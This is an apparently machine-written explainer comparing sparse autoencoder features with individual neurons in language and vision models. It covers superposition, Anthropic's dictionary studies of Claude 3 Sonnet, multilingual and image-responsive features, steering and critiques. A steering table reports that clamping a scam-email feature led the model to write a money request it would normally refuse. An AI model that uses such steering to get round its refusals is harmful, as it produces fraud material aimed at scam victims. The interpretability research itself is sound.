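# Multilingual and multimodal sparse autoencoder features compared with individual neurons

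## Background: neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers called activations. To explain what the network computes, researchers have to choose a unit for analysing these numbers. The obvious unit is the neuron, a single number in one of the network's hidden layers. Since 2023, many researchers have preferred the feature, which a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the first network's activations. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, some in several languages and some in pictures as well as text. Neurons in the same networks often seem to respond to several unrelated things.

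Researchers disagree about why sparse autoencoder features differ from neurons. The models may hold shared concepts that their neurons mix together. Alternatively, the neurons may be interpretable, and earlier studies may have interpreted them poorly. Training the autoencoder may also produce some of the difference. Much of the disagreement depends on small technical details, including which numbers a study counts as neurons.

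### Neurons and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a channel through which all the layers pass information to one another. Each layer takes its input from the vector by a linear projection and adds its result back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, a running sum called the residual stream.

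Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) contain the neurons and process each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the stream's length. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector after the nonlinear function has been applied, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a "context-gated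 steering vector" because the context determines how much of that vector is added.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream has to carry the results of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

One entry of the stream vector is called a coordinate. Like a neuron, it is a single number that changes with the input, but it is a different kind of unit. If someone rotates the residual stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, every coordinate holds a different number but the model's outputs stay exactly the same. So nothing in the architecture ties a concept to a coordinate. Rotating the neurons in the same way doesn't preserve the outputs, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. For example,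 ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a set of axes that affects the result in this way a privileged basis, and they generally reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. A privileged basis is a reason to expect concepts to line up with single neurons, but it does not guarantee that they will.

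Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from the finding that coordinates in trained transformers do carry some special significance, which the theory doesn't predict. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each dimension and so favours the existing axes. It rules out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes. Even so, a side effect of the optimiser is a much weaker reason to expect a concept to lie on one axis than a nonlinear function is.

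Studies nonetheless call both units "neurons" when comparing them with features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used neurons from an MLP layer. The baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) consists mostly of residual-stream coordinates from an image model, and the paper also calls the autoencoder's own units "neurons". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work compared features with the MLP layer's outputs, in which the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. On a grammar task, they needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the real neurons. Coordinates are therefore a weak baseline, and a finding that features are cleaner than coordinates needs a separate test before it can be applied to neurons.

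### The two signs of a gated neuron

ReLU neurons have activations of zero or more. Most recent language models, among them Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons, whose activations can also be negative. A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector *g* and a linear input vector *u*. For a stream vector *x* (after normalisation), the version called SwiGLU computes

activation = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*), where Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

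Swish is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to zero when *z* is large and negative. For slightly negative *z* it dips a little below zero. The gate and the input can each be positive or negative, which makes four cases:

| Gate reading | Input reading | Swish of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
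| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

A gated neuron can activate strongly, with either sign, only when its gate is positive. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and some now count poles instead of neurons because a neuron can serve a different function at each pole. Which pole is called "positive" is a convention, since flipping the signs of both the input and output vectors leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged.

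Ignoring the sign of a neuron's activation can hide what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's gate is open only for negative activations, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

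Even separating positive from negative activations can be too coarse. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate was positive and its input negative, and where these activations were strongest, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". They found no pattern when gate and input were both positive. In the 17% of cases where both were negative, they found a clear pattern, with the strongest activations occurring where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". Those activations are positive but weak, so a list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed them.

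### Polysemantic units and the superposition hypothesis

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The standard example of a polysemantic unit is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The term "polysemantic" describes what a unit responds to without explaining why, and whether it applies depends on what the observer counts as one concept.

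The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in its space of activations. If concept A is present with strength *a* and concept B with strength *b*, the activation vector is *a* times A's direction plus *b* times B's direction. Only this step from concepts to vector has to be linear, so the concepts may be complicated functions of the input. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A readable neuron is the special case in which a concept's direction runs along that neuron's axis.

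A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles. If the angles may be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n* for any fixed tolerance. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using these nearly perpendicular directions. This causes interference, since one active concept looks like a faint activation of others. The interference does little harm when concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

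Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that a network can learn to do this. They trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The features also differed in importance, meaning how heavily errors on them counted in training. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were usually present, but as they became rarer it stored more than five, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other arrangements. The team said it is very unclear how far the result extends to real networks.

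Superposition across neurons makes some neurons polysemantic, because there are more concepts than neurons to hold them. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two concepts lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) in the space of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts. There is no superposition, because the directions are perpendicular and there are no more concepts than neurons. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others: concepts that a network stores nonlinearly, and representations that it composes without distinct features.

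Bricken and colleagues give another reason for mixed neurons, based on the training objective. A model with a single on-off neuron might face four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), rejects superposition as the explanation even for the InceptionV1 neurons that made the idea popular.

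### Three concepts on two coordinates

A small example shows how superposition would affect individual units. Three concepts can be represented in a vector with two coordinates as directions 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Neither coordinate corresponds to a single concept. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it doesn't distinguish B from C. The second is 0 for A, positive for B and negative for C.

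An encoder can use the three concept directions as its own. For each concept, it takes the dot product of the vector and that concept's direction, then applies a ReLU. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero.

| Active concepts | Vector | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
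| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is active, its reading is exact. When A and B are active together, their interference lowers each reading from 1 to 0.5. When all three are active, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. How much this interference matters depends on sparsity. If each concept is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one. If each is present in half the inputs, the share is 57%.

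Packing concepts more tightly produces false readings as well as weak ones. Five concepts in the same plane sit 72 degrees apart, and each then reads 0.31 when a neighbour is active. A bias term that subtracts 0.31 before the ReLU removes the false reading but also cuts the true one to 0.69, which a larger weight can restore.

### Sparse autoencoders

In the example the three directions were known. In a real model nobody knows them, or how many there are, or whether the activations have this form at all. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions using nothing but a large sample of activation vectors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write it in the form that most later work varies. For an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes the activation of each feature *i*:

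*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features:

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

In the encoder, *w*ᵢ is the direction whose presence the feature measures, and the bias *b*ᵢ sets how strongly that direction must be present for the feature to activate. In the decoder, *d*ᵢ is the direction people mean when they describe a feature as a direction in the model, and *c* is a constant offset. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each feature's activation and so favours reconstructions that use few features. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty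 includes the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖ because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector, by shrinking every *f*ᵢ and lengthening every *d*ᵢ to compensate.

The penalty also makes all active features somewhat too weak. Suppose a feature of unit length should have an activation of 1. If its activation is *f*, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the activation is 0.95.

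The features an autoencoder learns make up its dictionary, and the number of features is its width. The expansion factor is the width divided by the length of *x*. Bricken and colleagues decomposed an MLP layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, which are expansion factors of 1 to 256. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. They decomposed the residual stream halfway through the model instead of an MLP layer, partly because the stream is smaller and takes less compute to work on, and partly because using it should help where a model spreads one concept over the neurons of several layers.

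Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder over stronger algorithms because they worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU is about as powerful as the MLP layers it is meant to explain.

The loss does not depend on what the features mean or on how the model later uses the activations. In the three-concept example, an autoencoder with six features instead of three can assign one to each concept and one to each pair, at 60-degree intervals around the circle. With suitable biases, it can then reconstruct every single concept and every pair of full-strength concepts exactly, using one active feature each time. The loss is therefore lower for this dictionary than for the one with three features, even though half of its features represent combinations and the feature for A is inactive whenever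 B is also present. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, although they considered the appearance of similar features in different models some evidence that models really are composed of features.

Later designs change parts of this recipe:

- A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the K most active features on each input, setting the others to zero (BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so that some inputs can use more features than others).
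- A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature a threshold that it learns in training, below which the activation becomes zero and above which it passes through at full size.
- A Matryoshka autoencoder nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each of them to rebuild the vector by itself, which pushes the early features to be general.
- A transcoder takes in what enters an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so that its features stand in for the layer's computation and not just for one set of activations.

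### Two kinds of vision-language model

Claims about features that respond to both images and text concern two different kinds of model. An example of the first kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has separate image and text encoders, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. Training on a very large collection of captioned images increases the similarity between the vectors of an image and its own caption, and reduces the similarity between the vectors of an image and the captions of other images. The encoders share nothing before these final vectors, so no neuron in CLIP receives both an image and a sentence. A feature that covers both must therefore be a feature of the space that the final vectors share.

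A generative vision-language model writes text in answer to an image and a prompt. LLaVA is a typical open example. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, one for each patch. A projection converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes image and text tokens together. Because both go through the same layers, a single neuron, coordinate or feature can respond to a photograph of a bridge and to the word "bridge". This isn't guaranteed, since the model could instead represent image tokens in separate directions. LLaVA's image encoder is the first part of CLIP's, so an experiment on LLaVA may measure CLIP's image features or the language model's, depending on which part of the model the autoencoder is trained on.

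## The case that features carry shared concepts and neurons mix them

The AI company Anthropic has made the fullest case that a model holds shared concepts and that its neurons mix them. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), its summary for a general audience, reports that many neurons together represent each concept and that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Features are patterns of neuron activation that recur across contexts, and Anthropic compares them to words built from letters. It also reports that features respond to images of a thing as well as to its name or description in many languages.

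The argument depends on three claims all being true. The first is that most neurons respond to unrelated things, while most features respond to one concept. The second is that a feature still responds when its concept appears in another language or in a picture, so it detects more than particular words. The third is that changing a feature's activation changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept, which suggests that the model itself uses the direction the autoencoder found. Superposition would explain both why neurons mix concepts and why directions can each match a single one.

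### The one-layer model of 2023

The first evidence came from a small language model, a transformer with a single layer, in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active isn't enough to tell which of the four is in the input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the model's 512 neurons and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

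They began with features whose meaning a computer can check. One responds to Arabic script, which occupies known ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose with activation strength, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation exceeded 5.

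No neuron responded to Arabic the way the feature did. The team looked at the 20 texts that activated each neuron most, and Arabic appeared for only one neuron, in one of its 20 texts. The neuron that correlated best with the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. It was also the best match for a Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1. Bricken and colleagues think languages are good candidates for sharing a neuron because a passage is nearly always in one language, so the signals seldom interfere. In a comment published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described a replication on another one-layer model. In that model, one neuron accounted well for 4% of the feature directions, and two to ten neurons accounted well for another 4%. The remaining 92% involved many neurons.

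These examples were hand-picked, so one member of the team, Adam Jermyn, also scored a wider sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave higher scores when he had a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the inputs that activated the unit and the output tokens it promoted. Earlier work had often judged neurons only by their strongest activations. Many mixed neurons appear to represent a single concept at that strength and respond to others only at lower strengths, so Jermyn scored samples from the whole range, one band of activation at a time. The team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median for bands of feature activation was 12.

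Automated scoring, which the later work also uses, ranked features above neurons too. A language model reads examples of text that activate a unit and writes an explanation. It then uses only the explanation to predict the unit's activations on new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge whether a unit would promote a given output token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

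Two further results make it less likely that the autoencoder invented the features. When the team randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model, many of the resulting features each responded to a single token, and the team could find no sensible description for others. The trained model therefore contributes structure that the text alone does not supply. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. A typical feature of the first model had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

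This evidence supports the contrast between mixed neurons and cleaner features, at least in a tiny model and largely on one person's ratings. It doesn't yet support the claim that features carry shared concepts. The Arabic feature fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, but these share a script, and the feature fires whatever the text is about. A multilingual feature does nearly the opposite, firing on a particular subject regardless of script.

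### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The claim about shared concepts comes from a study of a much larger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at its middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

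| Dictionary | Number of features | Dead | Still in use (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The reconstructions from all three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features missed up to 35%. The autoencoders' training data resembled part of the text Anthropic used to train Sonnet, and it included no images or chat-format conversations.

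The dictionaries were also incomplete. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A dictionary's width affects which concepts get their own features and how specific those features are. A concept that is rare enough in the text gets no feature of its own, and one San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary splits into eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary.

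To test whether features mean what their labels suggest, the team picked four with straightforward descriptions: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on a four-point scale. A score of 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the whole passage, and a score of 3 meant it cleanly identified the text where the feature fired. The strongest activations all matched their descriptions closely, but the weaker ones often did not.

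### The bridge in other languages and in photographs

Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, after removing any English in brackets. They show results for Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In all six, the feature had the highest average activation of any in the 34M dictionary. Shared spelling can't explain this because, although the Greek article writes the English name in Greek letters, the Chinese and Vietnamese names are translations of it.

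Other features near this one cover several languages too. The word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" strongly activates five features:

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, including Russian
- a feature for words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including German ones
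- a feature for famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

So even where features cross languages, the model's activity for one familiar object divides among several of them, with overlapping meanings.

The six sentences are good evidence that a feature of this kind can exist, but little evidence of how common such features are. Templeton and colleagues state that many features are multilingual, but they give no count and no rate over a random sample. A famous bridge is also an easy case because it is a single object with an established name in each language. Words such as "fair" or "home" have translations that only partly match their meaning, and a feature for one of them might behave differently. The feature also responds weakly to other bridges in English, but the study does not report how it responded to Greek or Korean sentences about them. Anthropic's researchers later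 measured sharing more systematically in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Programming languages are a rare case in which some features failed to generalize fully. A feature for code errors fired on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Features for Python syntax generalized to some extent to similar languages such as Java, but not to distant ones such as Haskell. The researchers suspected that more abstract features would span more programming languages, but the error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

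The image result is more surprising because the autoencoders had never received activations from images. All four features that Opus rated also responded to relevant pictures, as did two features related to computer security. The insecure-code feature activated on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a program) activated on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

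The autoencoder was trained on text, so training could not have fitted these features to pictures. Their response to pictures has to come from Sonnet, which must represent a photograph of the bridge and the words "Golden Gate Bridge" at least partly along the same direction. This is the strongest single argument that the features reflect something in the model and don't merely summarize the autoencoder's training text.

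The team chose the images by hand, though, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Some features activated strongly on many pictures regardless of content, so the researchers excluded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activated most strongly on a photograph of the bridge. Two of the next three related to San Francisco and the other to landmarks and nature trails. On the Wikipedia sentences, the bridge feature ranked first without such a filter.

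Training on text alone also limits what the dictionaries could reveal, because an autoencoder learns a direction only if it helps rebuild the activations in its training data. Suppose Sonnet uses one set of directions for both text and images, and another only for images, perhaps for textures or an object's position in the frame. Text would never activate the second set, so the autoencoder would not learn it. Any dictionary feature with a clear meaning for images would then also have a meaning for text, however many image-only directions the model had. The result therefore establishes that some directions are shared, but not what fraction of the model's image representation they make up. The study gives no separate figure for how well the dictionaries rebuild activations from images.

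### What steering adds

A feature could track the bridge perfectly without affecting anything the model does. To test for an effect, the researchers ran Sonnet with one feature fixed at a chosen value. They split each residual-stream vector into the part that the autoencoder rebuilds and the error it leaves over. They then changed one feature in the rebuilt part and put the two back together. Because the decoder simply adds up feature directions, the operation reduces to

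*x*′ = *x* + (*v* − *f*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the feature's ordinary activation, *v* the new value and *d*ᵢ the feature's direction. The team did this at every token, and it expressed *v* as a multiple of the highest activation that the feature had reached on the training data.

| Feature | New value | Effect on Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | It described itself as the bridge |
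| Transit infrastructure | 5 × maximum | It mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | It produced an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 × maximum | It gave the result that faulty code would have had without the fault |
| Addition | 5 × maximum | It gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Scam emails | 10 × maximum | It wrote a request for money that it would normally refuse to write |

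Anthropic put the first of these online for 24 hours as *Golden Gate Claude*. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", while the ordinary model said it had no physical form.

The researchers labelled these features using text that activated them, then steered with them on prompts where they were inactive. The labels still predicted the effects, which is good evidence that the model uses these directions. However, interesting effects typically required activations beyond anything in the training data, and values around 100 times the maximum produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The researchers suspect that strong settings are necessary because they changed one feature at a time, whereas related features normally activate together. A direction that makes the model describe itself as a bridge at ten times its natural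 maximum may have a smaller or different role at its natural strength.

Removing features that are naturally active avoids this difficulty. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how strongly it preferred "Sacramento" to "Albany". They then set each active feature to zero, one at a time. The five features whose removal had the largest effect on this preference were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These closely match the steps a person would take to reach the answer. The team admits that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method found mostly features tied to the wording of the input or the output.

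The team compared steering with features to only one other method. For each of seven concepts, it steered with the difference between the model's average activations on a few examples with the concept and a few without it. This worked about as well as the feature for two concepts and failed for five. But the team had picked these seven because steering with the feature had already succeeded, which favours the features. It didn't report steering with individual neurons, or testing whether a feature has the same effect when the prompt is a picture or is in another language.

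### The comparison with neurons

The residual stream includes the output of every earlier MLP layer, so a feature might just be a copy of an earlier neuron. If so, researchers could read the neuron and wouldn't need the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues tested this by correlating the activations of a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary with those of every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. For a random set of features, they also looked at what activated the best-matching neuron and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the feature and the neuron. The features didn't correlate strongly with any coordinate of the residual stream either.

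Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same correlation of 0.3. In a simulation with random activations, the highest correlation among a very large number of neurons was below 0.02. By that standard 0.3 is very large, and features are much more closely related to individual neurons than chance would predict.

The two readings answer different questions, and a worked case helps to separate them. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens. A neuron is active on all of those tokens and also on nine other concepts, each just as common as the first, so that it is active on 1% of tokens in total. If both units are simply on or off, their correlation is

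√[(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.999)] ≈ 0.31

A neuron that responded every time the concept appeared, but divided its activity among ten concepts, would thus have a correlation of about 0.3 with the feature. That is far above chance, as Aizi found, but the neuron still can't substitute for the feature. The formula gives the same 0.31 whether the other nine concepts are unrelated to the first or are also famous bridges. A low correlation therefore shows that the feature and the neuron are different units, but not that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts, since a neuron with one broad meaning would correlate just as weakly with a feature that has a narrow one.

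The direct comparisons are therefore stronger evidence. In the first, the researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features. The neurons seemed significantly less interpretable and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. In the second, Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used its explanations to predict activations on new text, as in the one-layer study. The features scored significantly higher on average. In the third, Opus applied the four-point scale to random features and to random neurons from the layer just before, and rated the features' activations as significantly more specific.

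Because these samples were random, they are better evidence about typical units than the tests with languages and images. But they are small compared with a million features, and the study doesn't mention blinding for the inspection by eye, whereas the 2023 ratings were blinded. The results also depend on how well people and Opus interpreted the neurons, and in 2026 defenders of neurons argued that neurons had been misinterpreted in such comparisons.

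Templeton and colleagues compared features and neurons on how easy they are to explain and how specific they are, but report no results for neurons on the translated Wikipedia sentences or the photographs. The correlation test also used the 1M dictionary, while the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the 34M one. The study therefore doesn't show that features are more multilingual or more multimodal than neurons. A neuron with many uses might well respond to the bridge in Greek, in Korean and in a photograph, along with other things.

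### Activations that do not fit the label

Features are named for their strongest activations, which are a small minority. Judging by eye from the study's plot, Aizi estimated that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations were strong enough for the name to fit. Opus had rated text at the feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. Aizi compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate only in extreme cases. Shutting a system down whenever its code-error feature was active would cause many false alarms, while waiting for a strong activation would miss real errors.

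Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, reached a similar view and called the features "leaky". Burget estimated that the labels are trustworthy only for activations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the study's plots, and few activations are that strong. Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, replied that the cause might be messy information inside the model or interference from other concepts, rather than a flaw in the autoencoder, and that it would be valuable to find out which.

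Templeton and colleagues had raised the problem themselves and offered several explanations. The strength of an activation in Sonnet may represent how likely it is that a concept is present. A feature may respond most to central examples and less to related ones, as the bridge feature does with other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder may separate concepts imperfectly, directions that are not quite perpendicular may interfere with each other, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths. The team was not very worried. Their main reason was that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does. They also argued that weak activations are often still related to the label, and they had observed that rounding the weakest ones down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

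The reply is partly right. If 90% of a feature's activations are at 5% of its maximum and the other 10% are at 60%, the strong ones still supply 57% of its total activation. A feature can therefore be off-topic most of the time it is active and still contribute mainly when it is on topic. But the link between activation strength and effect is less secure than the reply implies. Bricken and colleagues showed that a feature's effect on the output grew roughly in proportion to its activation in a one-layer model, but they had no conclusive argument for deeper models. Templeton and colleagues measured the link across the active features on two prompts, including the sentence about Kobe Bryant, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between how strongly a feature was active and how much removing it changed the output. The Lakers feature had one of the five largest effects but was only the 70th most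 active. This evidence doesn't refute the reply, because it compares different features rather than weak and strong activations of the same feature, but it does mean that a low activation doesn't guarantee a small effect.

The criticism also matters for the comparison with neurons, because Bricken and colleagues had used weak activations as evidence against neurons. They warned that a neuron can seem to represent one concept at its strongest activations but mix several at weaker ones, and the same is evidently true of some features. Their ratings covered the whole activation range for both features and neurons, but they divided it into 11 bands of equal width and sampled each band equally. The lowest band therefore supplies 9% of the samples, even for a feature that spends 90% of its active time there. As a result, the median score of 12 makes features look more interpretable than a random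 sample of their activations would. Neurons were sampled the same way, so the gap between the two is still informative, but "monosemantic" is too strong a word for many of the features.

Burget also complained that some features activate only weakly, or not at all, on text that plainly matches their label. The study's "Rwanda" feature, for instance, did not seem to fire on the word "Rwanda" in its own examples. A feature's sensitivity is how reliably it responds when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues say they found this difficult to measure, because it is hard to collect text about an abstract concept without bias and because the feature may stand for something narrower than its label. They offered the six translated Wikipedia sentences as a basic check and left the rest to later work. Aizi proposed testing the bridge feature by searching a large body of text for the exact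 phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and recording how often the feature activates on it.

Whether one feature covers one concept depends heavily on the feature's sensitivity, or how reliably it is active when the concept is present. In a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between their Arabic feature and the presence of Arabic script. In their random examples, the feature missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", five times, and a different Arabic feature was active each time. Even a concept as easy to define as a script was therefore split across several features, so the inactivity of any one feature is weak evidence that its concept is absent.

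## The case that individual neurons are readable units

Neurons compared worst with sparse autoencoder features in studies of a one-layer model in 2023 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, where researchers mostly judged a neuron by the text that activated it. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons with newer open models and other methods. They argue that earlier work misjudged neurons because it ignored the sign of their activations and seldom checked how they affect the output. If they are right, many uses of sparse autoencoders are unnecessary. The model already computes its neurons, so studying them avoids having to train a sparse autoencoder whose features are approximations.

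### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Three years before the Sonnet dictionaries, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported individual neurons that respond to the same thing in photographs, drawings and writing. The neurons are in the image encoder of CLIP. The version studied is a convolutional network, so "neuron" here means one channel of its last convolutional layer, not a unit in a transformer's MLP. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of the character, and to a picture of the word "spider". A person detector in the older InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawn faces or to text.

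The text in these tests always appears inside an image. CLIP processes captions with a separate encoder, and Goh and colleagues considered agreement between the two encoders less interesting because CLIP is trained to produce it. They found that the image encoder had learned to read text in images. When they wrote "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. This multimodality is narrower than that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to ordinary text tokens as well as photographs.

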